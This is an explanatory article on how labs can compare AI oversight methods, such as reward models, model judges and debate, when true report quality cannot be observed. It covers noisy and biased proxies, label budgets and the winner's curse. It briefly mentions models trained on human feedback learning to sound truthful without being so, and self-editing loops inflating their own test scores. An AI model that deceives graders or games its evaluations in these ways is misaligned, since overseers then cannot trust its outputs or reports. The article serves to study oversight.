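# Choosing between AI oversight methods when the true target is never observed

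## What is being chosen, and why can the true target not be observed?

An oversight method is any procedure for judging or supervising the outputs of an AI system, such as having a person rate a chatbot's answers or having a second model score them automatically. Developers need these methods to train their systems and to find out how good they are, and oversight gets harder as the systems improve. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. A lab has to choose among several methods, but it can count how often each one reaches the right verdict only if someone knows the right verdicts.

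Suppose a lab is training an agent to write research reports. The agent gets a question, searches the web, runs some analysis and returns twenty pages with citations. The lab could grade these reports with a reward model, a single model acting as judge, or a debate between two models in front of a judge, but it has nobody who can reliably say which reports are right.

Labs already face choices much like this one. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 reward models and model judges on reports of this kind, because human assessment costs too much at the scale that training demands. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the case of an AI agent carrying out a social-science project, which involves many small decisions with several plausible answers and some unwritten rules. For instance, the agent should not compute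 hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up only the most surprising one, which is the only one a reader of the report would see.

### How the candidates work

A reward model is a model trained to score outputs. To build one, the lab shows human raters pairs of reports and asks which is better. It then trains a language model, often with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, to score the preferred report higher. After training, the reward model scores each new report in one pass, without the raters and without giving reasons. Everything it has learned about quality comes from the raters' choices. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true from false, the training teaches models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

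A judge is the person or model that decides which answer is right or better. The lab's single judge would be a general-purpose language model that receives the question, the report and perhaps a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and writes an assessment ending in a verdict. It can score one report, compare two or rank several. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests all three formats. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, Anthropic uses a model judge to score its own research agent on factual accuracy, source quality and tool use.

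In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. For a research report, one model defends the work and the other attacks it. Li and colleagues call the defender Alice and the attacker Bob. Suppose Alice's report rests on a statistical assumption, which holds if most published papers in the field are sound and support it. Alice claims that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is wrong, at most half do, so Alice has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, all of them among her two thirds. If Bob picks a paper at random from that group, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding a false claim. The judge then checks one paper instead of the whole literature. If Alice had claimed only 50 of 99 papers, one bad paper would defeat her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win if he can show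 that the argument is that fragile.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge for an assigned answer without an opponent. Michael and colleagues assign the wrong answer half the time, as a worst case of what training on human feedback might produce. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly loosened debate by allowing the critic to agree with the proposed answer after reading it.

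### What the lab does with a grade

The grades have two uses. One is training. The model in training is called the policy, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a typical recipe for policies that write research reports. A model judge scores each report from 0 to 1 on every criterion of a rubric, and the reward is the weighted average:

R(y) = Σ wᵣ sᵣ(y) / Σ wᵣ

Here y is the report, wᵣ is the weight of criterion r, and sᵣ(y) is the judge's score for the report on that criterion. If two criteria have weights of 3 and 1 and scores of 0.5 and 1, the reward is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. Smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use are added to this. The policy writes several reports on the same question, and the update makes it more likely to write reports like those with rewards above the group's average. Adding 0.2 to every reward in the group would not change the update.

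*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) states the general premise that training raises the expected reward under the grader in the hope of also raising the reward the lab would assign if it knew the truth.

The other use is evaluation. Two versions of the agent write reports on the same few hundred questions, and the lab releases the version with the better average grade. In evaluation, approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one only shifts an average. In training, however, the two mistakes have different effects. Elasky and colleagues note that approving a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

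### Why nobody has the right verdicts

The target is the quantity the lab cares about, here the true quality of a report, including whether its conclusions hold. A proxy is an observable quantity that the lab uses in place of the target. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) treats the true or "golden" reward function as generally inaccessible and a learned reward model as its proxy. The target can be impossible to observe for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

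The simplest reason the true target cannot be observed is that expert judgment takes too much time and money. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from real occupations, each expert comparison took over an hour on average. If a training run needed 100,000 comparisons, that would come to about fifty years of full-time work. Cheaper labels exist. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $2,260 for expert annotation of 640 long documents, but that is about $3.50 per document, which is probably too little to pay for checking the sources.

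Human judges are also limited by their competence. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time. On pairs of AI-written research reports, the figure in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) was 58%, where chance would give 50%, though that study used only ten pairs. Disagreement at least shows that something is wrong, but errors that everyone misses go unnoticed, and expert readers miss many. In an experiment described in *Keep calm and carry on*, researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers, and reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found about three of the nine on average. AI-written work can also have faults that readers cannot find from the text alone. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers to real scientific work, and 90 of those papers did not match their own code. More effort by the reader does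 not always help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people without special expertise who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Finally, the outcome may arrive too late. A report that forecasts the effect of a policy can't be properly graded until the policy has run for some years. This is an old problem in medicine. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) gives the example of AIDS trials, where doctors can measure the amount of virus in the blood well before they can count deaths. Technology companies similarly use what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls proxy metrics, short-run measurements that may be informative about long-run effects. Published research has the same delay. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covers 164 quantitative papers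 published between 2009 and 2018, of which about 49% replicated. A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, but a grader who had approved all 164 on publication would have approved far too many.

More money solves the cost problem but only part of the rest. It can pay for five experts per report instead of one, and if they err independently, their majority will be right more often than any one of them. It doesn't correct errors they all share. It reduces delay only where someone can rerun a study now instead of waiting for events, and rerunning studies is slow too. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the wider programme behind the replication figures took 865 researchers. Its results came years after the original papers, and no training run can be delayed that long.

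### Close in level, wrong in order

Because the lab must work with proxies, it matters how a proxy is wrong. Bias is a gap between the proxy's average reading and the target. For example, reward models tend to favour longer answers, so Liu and colleagues compared only reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other. Noise is the random scatter of readings around their average, as when a judge grades the same report twice and gives it 71 and then 78. An unbiased proxy equals the target on average for each kind of case, however far single readings scatter. A judge that scores long reports five points too high and short ones five points too low is therefore biased, even if its errors cancel out across all the reports.

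To pick a method, however, the lab needs to know how the candidates rank more than their exact scores. In the invented scores below, the target is the share of report pairs in which a method picks the truly better report. The lab cannot see that column, but it can see each method's accuracy on an easy benchmark of short answers and its agreement with a small panel of experts.

| | Target (hidden) | Easy benchmark | Expert panel |
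|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 61 | 81 | 63 |
| Single judge | 65 | 86 | 67 |
| Debate | 68 | 90 | 66 |
| Average size of error | | 21 | 2 |
| Method with the top score | Debate | Debate | Single judge |
| Selection regret | | 0 | 3 |

The easy benchmark overstates every method by 20 points or more and still puts them in the right order. The expert panel is never more than 2 points off and picks the wrong winner. Subtraction explains it. If each reading is the target plus an error, then

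proxy gap = target gap + difference between the errors

An error that is the same for every method does not affect the comparison between them. Debate's true lead over the single judge is 3 points, but the panel underrates debate by 2 and overrates the judge by 2, so it scores debate 1 point behind. The table does not show whether those 2-point errors are bias or noise. If they are noise, a larger panel would probably rank the two correctly, but if they are bias, a larger panel with the same bias would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

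Selection regret, in the bottom row, is how much worse the chosen method does on the target than the best one available. For the expert panel, it is 68 minus 65, or 3. Ranking errors add to regret only if they change which method is chosen. If the panel had ranked debate first and only swapped the reward model and the single judge at the bottom, its regret would have been zero.

### Proxies at two levels

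The lab therefore needs two kinds of proxy. A debate verdict or a reward-model score is a proxy for the quality of a report. To choose between debate and the reward model, the lab also needs an observable measure of how well each one grades, which is a proxy for the worth of the method.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark for comparing methods has 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question, each set with an accepted order. Its ground truth, meaning the answers or scores accepted as correct for the test, came mostly from models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports against rubrics, and annotators with or working towards a PhD discarded the cases where they completely disagreed. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with two model judges, after some human filtering. Chen and colleagues warn of circularity in a similar benchmark, whose labels came mostly from a model judge.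 Liu's benchmark may have the same problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relative of one of the scorers, has the best average score on it, about 79% against 64% for the best reward model.

The form of the test can also change which judge a lab would choose. Given two reports, GPT-4.1 picked the better one 92% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 82%. Given three, GPT-4.1 picked the best one 60% of the time and Gemini 91%.

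If the lab wants the method for training, even a perfect accuracy figure doesn't directly measure what it needs to know, which is how good the trained policy will be. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the gold standard as running the full training with each reward model and evaluating the resulting policies. Because that is prohibitively expensive, they predict the outcome from cheaper tests. One common measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which a reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues attribute its popularity largely to convenience, since it needs only preference labels. Kenton and colleagues do no training, and say they measure judge accuracy as a proxy for a protocol's usefulness in training.

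Equally accurate supervisors can produce students with different accuracy. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger student model learns from a weaker model's labels. They construct two situations where the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when it cannot represent the supervisors' largest mistakes, because it then cannot copy them.

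Researchers who want firmer ground truth study tasks that have it. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles with checkable answers, and they only hypothesize that their findings carry over to fuzzier work. Sandwiching experiments test whether non-experts can match experts' judgments with a model's help, so they require tasks that experts can do. The lab's research reports fall into neither group of tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers debate alongside two forms of reward modelling, notes that open-ended agent work often lacks checkable labels, and concludes that it is premature to rank these methods for agents in production.

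## When does an unbiased but noisy score rank two methods correctly?

Suppose the lab wants to choose between a reward model and a single judge, each of which scores research reports from 0 to 10. It asks an expert to score each report once, then checks which method's scores are closer to the expert's. The expert is unbiased, so many scores of one report would average out to its true quality, but any single score may be off by a point or more. Given enough reports, this comparison picks the better method even if the expert's errors are much larger than either method's.

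### Why the noise cancels

Call the true quality of a report t, the expert's score y and the expert's error e, so that y = t + e. If a method gives the report a score of a, its squared error against the expert is

(y − a)² = (t − a)² + 2e(t − a) + e²

The first term on the right is the squared error against the truth, which is what the lab wants to know. The middle term averages to zero if the expert's errors average to zero on every report and have nothing to do with the method's score. The last term averages to the variance of the expert's errors, σ², which is the same for every method. On average, therefore,

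error against the expert = error against the truth + σ²

For example, suppose the reward model scores every report 0.15 too low and the judge scores every report 0.05 too high. Their true squared errors are 0.0225 and 0.0025, a gap of 0.02. If the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the measured squared errors average 1.0225 and 1.0025, and the gap is still 0.02. Nearly all of each measured error comes from the expert's noise, so the lab can use these numbers to tell which method is better but not how accurate either one is.

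Economists have studied the same problem in forecasts of volatility, the variance of a stock's return on a given day. Nobody can observe the variance even afterwards, because each day yields only one daily return. The square of that return equals the variance on average (if the mean return is zero), but it is very noisy. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, calls a loss function (a rule for scoring the distance between forecast and outcome) "robust" if scoring against any unbiased proxy ranks any two forecasts the same way as scoring against the true variance. Squared error is robust. Researchers in causal inference rely on the same cancellation when they test estimates of an unobservable effect against pseudo-outcomes, which are numbers computed from observed data that equal the effect on average.

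### What breaks without each assumption

The expert has to be unbiased. If the expert is 0.1 too strict on every report, the reward model appears to be only 0.05 too low and the judge 0.15 too high, so the lab picks the reward model even though the judge is more accurate. This bias reverses the ranking despite being a tenth as large as the noise, which had a standard deviation of 1 and left the ranking intact in expectation. The bias matters because it shifts the labels towards whichever method gives lower scores. An equal error in every method's final score would not change the ranking.

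Errors that cancel only across reports can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the expert scores long reports 0.5 too high and short ones 0.5 too low. Apart from noise, a method with the same bias gets a measured squared error of zero, while a method that is always right gets 0.25. In finance, Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, consider it natural that realised variance, a common proxy built from returns within the day, is biased. Model judges are often biased too, and a later section covers which of their errors reverse a ranking.

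The noise must also be independent of the methods' outputs. If the lab trained the reward model on the same expert scores it now uses for the test, the model may have memorised them. Its measured error would then be zero, while its true squared error would be 1, the full variance of the expert's noise. Fresh scores from the same expert fix this only if the new errors are unrelated to the old ones.

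Finally, the cancellation depends on squaring the errors. Suppose the target is the probability that a finding will replicate, which is 30%. The label is 1 if a single attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it averages 0.3 and is unbiased. One method outputs 0.3 and the other always outputs 0.

| | Outputs 0.3 (correct) | Always outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error against the label | 0.21 | 0.30 |
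| Average absolute error against the label | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Absolute error ranks the wrong method first because it is smallest at the median of the labels, which here is 0. Patton found large distortions of this kind in common practice. When squared daily returns are the proxy and returns are normally distributed, the forecast with the lowest average absolute error is less than half the true variance. Researchers also took square roots before squaring the error to reduce the influence of extreme days, but this makes a forecast of 64% of the true variance look best. A better proxy reduces the distortion. With 78 five-minute returns a day instead of one daily return, the 64% rises to about 99%.

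*On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) proves which loss functions rank two methods correctly when the label is unbiased but noisy. The loss must be linear in the label, apart from a term that does not involve the forecast. Squared error qualifies because, for label y and forecast a, it expands to y² − 2ya + a². The y² term is the same for both methods, and the other terms contain y only to the first power, so only the label's average matters for them. Only losses of this form preserve the size of the expected gap between the methods as well as its sign. Noise can make rankings of median forecasts wrong even when the label is unbiased, and Hoga and Dimitriadis advise extreme caution about published comparisons that used absolute error on figures such as inflation and GDP growth. In their simulations, the problems got worse as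 the sample grew.

Two robust losses can still disagree. Patton compared two forecasts of the volatility of IBM's shares. Squared error favoured one, though not significantly, while a loss based on the ratio of outcome to forecast significantly favoured the other, at the 5% level, with three of the four proxies he tried. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) shows that two robust losses may even produce completely contradictory rankings. When both forecasts are imperfect, their order depends on which mistakes one minds most. Noise doesn't cause this disagreement, so the lab would have to decide which mistakes matter most even if it could see the truth.

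### What the noise costs

The noise cancels in the average, but it makes any finite test less reliable. If the second method gives a report a score of b, the difference between the two squared errors on that report is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = true difference + 2e(b − a)

The e² has dropped out because both methods face the same reading. What remains of the noise has variance 4(a − b)²σ², which is the squared-error case of a formula that Hoga and Dimitriadis derive for all robust losses. Noise therefore matters less when the two methods give similar scores. For a 95% chance that the average difference has the right sign, the lab needs about

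n = (1.645 × 2dσ / gap)²

reports, where d is the root-mean-square difference between the methods' scores and the gap is the difference between their true squared errors. In the example the scores are always 0.2 apart and the gap is 0.02. With σ = 1 that comes to about 1,080 reports, whereas a single report would give the lab only a 52% chance of choosing correctly. With σ = 3 it needs nine times as many, about 9,700. Real methods don't make the same error on every report, and this variation between cases raises the number further, even if the labels are perfect.

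The lab should test both methods against the same readings. If each method had its own expert reading, the e² terms would no longer cancel, and with normally distributed noise the lab would need about 27,700 reports instead of 1,080. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, give similar advice for a slightly different setting, where people rate the outputs themselves. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators of machine-translated segments and used these to simulate many smaller studies. They strongly recommend that the same rater grade every system's translation of a given text, so that a harsh rater is harsh on every system.

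A less noisy proxy helps as well. Hoga and Dimitriadis tested this on forecasts of US economic growth, where a forecast made one quarter ahead should beat one made four quarters ahead. True growth is unobservable, so they used estimates based on spending, on income and on a combination of the two as proxies. More precise proxies gave stronger evidence that the shorter-range forecasts were better.

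### Labels that are simply right or wrong

Squared error suits methods whose scores are on the same scale as the target, which a reward model's scores often aren't. The lab may prefer to have each method choose the better of two reports and count how often its choice matches an expert's.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, analyse this kind of comparison. Each case has one correct answer out of two, and each label is correct with probability q, which is above one half. Cases on which the methods agree don't affect the comparison, whatever the label. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. A correct label gives that method the point and a wrong label gives it to the other. If the better method leads by ε in true accuracy, its average lead on the labels is therefore

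qε − (1 − q)ε = (2q − 1)ε

At q = 0.7, a true lead of 2 points shrinks to 0.8 points but keeps its sign. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the measured lead. If the methods are 80% and 82% accurate and all errors are independent, the methods disagree on about 31% of cases. A 95% chance of choosing correctly then requires the following numbers of cases.

| Label accuracy (q) | Measured lead, in points | Cases needed |
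|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2,100 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3,300 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 5,800 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 13,000 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 52,000 |

The 70% row is plausible. Two experts who are each right 70% of the time, and who err independently, agree on 58% of cases, the same rate as for the AI-written reports in *The Alien Space of Science*. If each comparison takes an hour, 13,000 comparisons take more than six years of full-time work. The lab can save about two thirds of that time by running both methods first and asking experts only about the roughly 4,000 cases where the methods disagree. Methods that make many of the same mistakes disagree less often, so comparing them takes even fewer labels.

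All this assumes that the labels are equally accurate wherever the methods disagree. Dorner and Hardt also work out what happens if they aren't. Let B be the share of cases where only the better method is right, and W the share where only the worse one is. Let q_B and q_W be the accuracy of the labels on those two groups. The better method's average lead on the labels is then

(2q_B − 1)B − (2q_W − 1)W

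B is larger than W by definition, so the ranking is safe whenever q_B is at least as high as q_W. This would hold, for example, if the better method failed only on the hardest cases, where the experts also err most. If q_W is higher, the ranking can flip. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 82%, B is 16.4% and W is 14.4%. If the labels are 84% accurate on the first group and 90% accurate on the second, the better method's measured lead is about −0.4 points. The ranking is then wrong, even though much less accurate labels, with 70% accuracy everywhere, would rank the methods correctly. According to Dorner and Hardt, this could happen if the worse method was trained on part of the test set and learned the mistakes in its labels.

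### One label for each case, or several?

A lab with money for 13,000 labels could have one expert judge each of 13,000 cases, or have three experts vote on each of about 4,300. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per case is better for choosing the more accurate of two methods, although taking a majority vote is common practice.

At q = 0.7, a majority of three independent experts is right 78% of the time. This multiplies the measured lead by 1.42, and the gain from three votes never exceeds 1.5 for any other q. Using the same labels on three times as many cases makes the lead easier to detect, because it divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73. In the example, three votes per case would require about 6,500 cases and 19,400 labels, against 13,000 labels with one per case. The proof covers only sufficiently large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for any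 budget, and a numerical search over more than four billion settings found no counterexample.

They allow three exceptions. First, the lab may want to know how accurate a method is rather than which method is better. With labels of 70% accuracy, a method that is right 82% of the time agrees with only 63% of the labels, and the lab can't correct for that without knowing q. Second, the cases may be expensive. If producing a case costs about as much as labelling it, one label per case and three per case work about equally well in the example above. An expert's hour probably costs more than generating two reports, so the theorem should apply to expert labels. With a cheap model as the labeller, the reports could easily be the larger expense.

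The remaining exception is a difference in label accuracy that favors the worse method. In the reversed example above, taking a majority vote of three experts raises the labels' accuracy from 84% to 93% on one group and from 90% to 97% on the other. The better method then leads by about 0.6 points. This works only if the experts' mistakes on a given case are independent.

Experiments with real ratings mostly agree with the theorem where it applies. Riley and colleagues compared rating each translated document once with rating half as many documents twice. They measured how often a repeat of the study would reproduce all of its significant differences, and they recommend single ratings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) studies how to spend a budget of calls to a language model on a multiple-choice benchmark. The best plan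 added new questions until they ran out, then new wordings of the prompt, and roughly halved the error.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found the opposite for some measures. They simulated comparisons of two models on questions such as how offensive a comment is, treating the whole spread of human answers as the truth. When they scored the models by absolute error, many ratings on fewer items worked better, sometimes as many as 100 per item. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item for a significant result. When they only counted which model came closer on each item, more items with fewer ratings worked better. Both findings are compatible with Dorner and Hardt's theorem, which concerns accuracy on questions with one correct answer. Also, noise doesn't cancel out in absolute error as it does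 in squared error, so averaging it away within each item probably helps absolute error more.

The formulas above assume the noise is independent from case to case, but a few raters usually label many cases each, and a rater who likes one method's style will favour it every time. Suppose each rater's preference shifts the lead they measure by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five raters sharing the work equally, the average shift has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The measured lead at q = 0.7 is only 0.8 points, so the lab's chance of choosing correctly can't rise above about 81%, however many cases they label. Reaching 95% would take at least 17 raters.

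*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves a related result for training reward models. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains even with unlimited examples from each, and the bound on the error is lowest when every example comes from a newly drawn rater. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a set of online comments that groups of raters had labelled in batches of 20. Their simulation needed 500 ratings to find a significant difference in accuracy between two models when it ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it accounted for them. One rating per comment was the cheapest choice in both cases. But on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the cheapest choice for accuracy was 40 ratings per conversation, so a small pilot would help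 the lab choose the number of ratings per item.

### Choosing when to stop training

Labs already use noisy labels to choose between versions of one model. A model trained for too long on flawed labels starts to memorise the flaws, so developers use early stopping: they set aside some labelled examples, test the model on them after each pass through the training data, and keep the version with the highest accuracy. Ideally the labels set aside would be clean, but often the lab has only flawed ones.

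Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, examine whether those are good enough. If a share η of the labels is wrong, and every wrong answer among c possible ones is equally likely, then

measured error rate = true error rate × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

With two possible answers, the factor is 1 − 2η, which equals Dorner and Hardt's 2q − 1. If the factor is positive and there are enough labels, the version that scores highest is the best one. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) uses the two-answer formula to show that developers can tune a model's settings on such labels without any correction. Toner and Storkey checked the general formula on images of handwritten digits with 36% of the labels corrupted. The factor was 0.6, and the measured accuracies lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

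They also prove that no other kind of noise has this guarantee for every possible set of models. In practice, noisy labels did better than the theory guarantees. Across ten image datasets and six ways of training, including datasets where some mistakes were more likely than others, stopping on noisy labels matched stopping on clean ones in 93% of settings. This was a lenient test, since a match only required the ranges of results over three runs to overlap. In one setting, noisy stopping averaged 54% accuracy and clean stopping 75%, and the ranges overlapped only because the noisy runs varied so much. But most of the other differences were small. In the first setting that Toner and Storkey list, both kinds of stopping reached about 88%, while training to the end reached 34%.

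The exceptions fit the condition on where the labels err. Toner and Storkey used labels that were 42% wrong, with each class mistaken for one particular other class. They used these labels to choose the depth of a decision tree, a model that classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests. The depth that looked best had a true accuracy 18% below the optimum. For a neural network trained on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same time. Using noisy accuracy to decide when to stop training also failed once a wrong label became more common than the right one for some kind of case, as when annotators call most wolves dogs.

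A lab that trains a reward model on its raters' choices can hold back some of those choices and use them to decide when to stop training. But if the raters consistently prefer longer reports, the held-back choices will have the same bias, and the version of the model that has best learned to reward length may score highest.

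## How often does noise pick the winner when many methods compete?

A lab will usually try many versions of a judge. Suppose it writes 20 prompts for the judge and tests each one on a different set of 400 pairs of research reports, with perfect labels. The prompts' true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. At that accuracy, testing on 400 pairs adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The prompt that comes first will score 84.2% on average, but its true accuracy will average only 80.8%. In about four out of five such comparisons, at least one of the other 19 prompts is truly more accurate than the winner.

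### Why the winner's score is too high

Even if every method's score is unbiased, the highest score overstates the winner's accuracy on average, because a method is more likely to come first when it gets lucky. Suppose two methods are both 70% accurate, and each independently scores 68% or 72% with equal probability. The higher score is 72% in three cases out of four, so the winner's score averages 71%.

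Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. The optimizer's curse is the same effect in decisions based on estimated payoffs. If the lab retests the winning method on new cases, the method's score will probably fall towards the average of the candidates. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

How far it falls depends on the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the candidates:

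reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance) = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

If true quality and noise both follow normal distributions, a candidate's expected true lead over the average is its measured lead times the reliability. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.867 standard deviations above the mean, and the scores have a standard deviation of √5. Therefore

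measured lead = 1.867 × √5 ≈ 4.18

expected true lead = 0.2 × 4.18 ≈ 0.84

overstatement = 0.8 × 4.18 ≈ 3.34

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this result for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will pass to their offspring.

With the same spread of quality and the same noise, the number of candidates changes the results as follows.

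| Candidates | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Best candidate's true lead | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 4.18 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.51 | 1.39 |

Trying more prompts increases the winner's true lead, but the measured lead grows five times as fast. Testing each prompt on more cases helps more. With 1,600 cases per prompt instead of 400, the reliability rises to 0.5 and the best-scoring of 20 prompts has an expected true lead of 1.32. That takes 32,000 labels, while testing 100 prompts on 400 cases each takes 40,000 and gives an expected true lead of only 1.12.

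A test that is reliable for one set of candidates can be nearly useless for another. If the 20 prompts were nearly identical, with true accuracies that varied by only a quarter of a point, the reliability would be under 0.02 and the winner's lead would be almost entirely luck. As with two methods, testing every prompt on the same cases reduces the noise.

### An inflated score is not the same as a wrong choice

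Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two ways a winner's score can be too high. In the example, the score exceeds the winner's own true quality by 3.34 points and the true quality of the best candidate by 2.31 points. The difference, 1.03 points, is the selection regret.

Regret depends only on which candidate the lab picks. If all the scores are equally noisy, multiplying every lead by 0.2 leaves the order unchanged, so the top scorer is still the best choice. The top scorer is the best prompt only one time in five, but every other prompt is even less likely to be the best. In simulations of experiments with real differences between the options, Berman and colleagues found that picking the highest raw score worked best for minimising regret. No single correction was best in all cases for estimating how good the winner is.

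Ranking methods by expected true lead can give a different order from ranking them by score when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one prompt leads the average by 4 points on a test with a noise standard deviation of 2, and another leads by 2 points on a longer test with a noise standard deviation of 1. Their expected true leads are 0.8 and 1.0, so the lab should pick the second.

Replacing a method that already works needs a higher bar. Say the lab's current prompt is known to be 81% accurate. The best-scoring new prompt will appear to beat it by about 3.2 points, yet on average the switch would lose about 0.2. By Hu and Tang's formula, the required lead over the current method is

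threshold = average shortfall of the candidates × noise variance / true variance

The average new prompt is 1 point worse than the current one, so the threshold is 1 × 4 / 1 = 4 points, or a score of 85%. Fewer than a quarter of such contests would produce a prompt that scores above it. If the average new prompt were as good as the current one, the threshold would be zero.

### How large the effect is in practice

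Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two systems with the same true accuracy, about 60%, on a test of 500 questions. One team tried 3 configurations and the other tried up to 50. Reporting the best score overstated accuracy by 1.5 points with 3 configurations and by 4.0 points with 50. The team with 50 reported the higher score in 94% of the trials.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 11 real models are harder to interpret. The best score exceeded their reference value by 1 to 3 points on average, but that reference is a weighted average over all the configurations that survived the search. The weights are nearly equal, since a configuration that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from comparing the best configuration with a typical one. When they compared the score from each reporting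 method with that method's own performance on fresh data, the best score was off by 0.22 points on average and their corrected score by 0.24.

Public leaderboards have many more entrants. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 of them, including SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks. In February 2026 it had 173 entrants, two of which tied for first place with 79.2%. To estimate how much luck had raised the top score, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, ranked the entrants on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on the set exceeded its score on the full test. Scaled to the full test, the estimate was 0.9 points. That is modest for 173 entrants, probably because most of them are far behind and the leaders tend to solve the same tasks. But the top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises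 were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 entrants in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the test.

Across the 14 leaderboards, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest figure came from a test with only 50 tasks. The check was to choose the winner on half the tasks and score it again on the other half. The winner's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it.

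### When a system keeps testing itself on the same cases

The overstatement can be much larger when an AI system repeatedly edits itself and checks every edit on the same small test. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) studied small language models whose prompts were edited by another model. The system kept any edit that raised its score on 40 maths problems, and Shawn then checked each accepted edit on 120 fresh problems. In one set of runs, the only large improvement available was removing a harmful instruction from the prompt. The system found it in most cases but also accepted other edits, and 30–42% of all accepted edits brought no gain on the fresh problems. In runs with no real gain to find, the system accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them brought no gain on the fresh problems. The most fragile model lost 4.9 points of accuracy in these runs.

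Hu and Tang ran a larger study and fixed its hypotheses in advance. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version. The system compared versions on the same 16, 64 or 256 questions in every round, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 other questions. They repeated this eight times in each of four settings.

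The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Accuracy still often improved. On a task of sorting questions by type, the two models tested gained about 14 points with 16 questions and 20 to 24 points with 256. On school maths, no version of the procedure gained more than about 3 points. The damage that Shawn reports appeared in the exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones. On one task, the system's own score rose by 12.5 points while its true accuracy fell by 0.6, which is within the margin of error.

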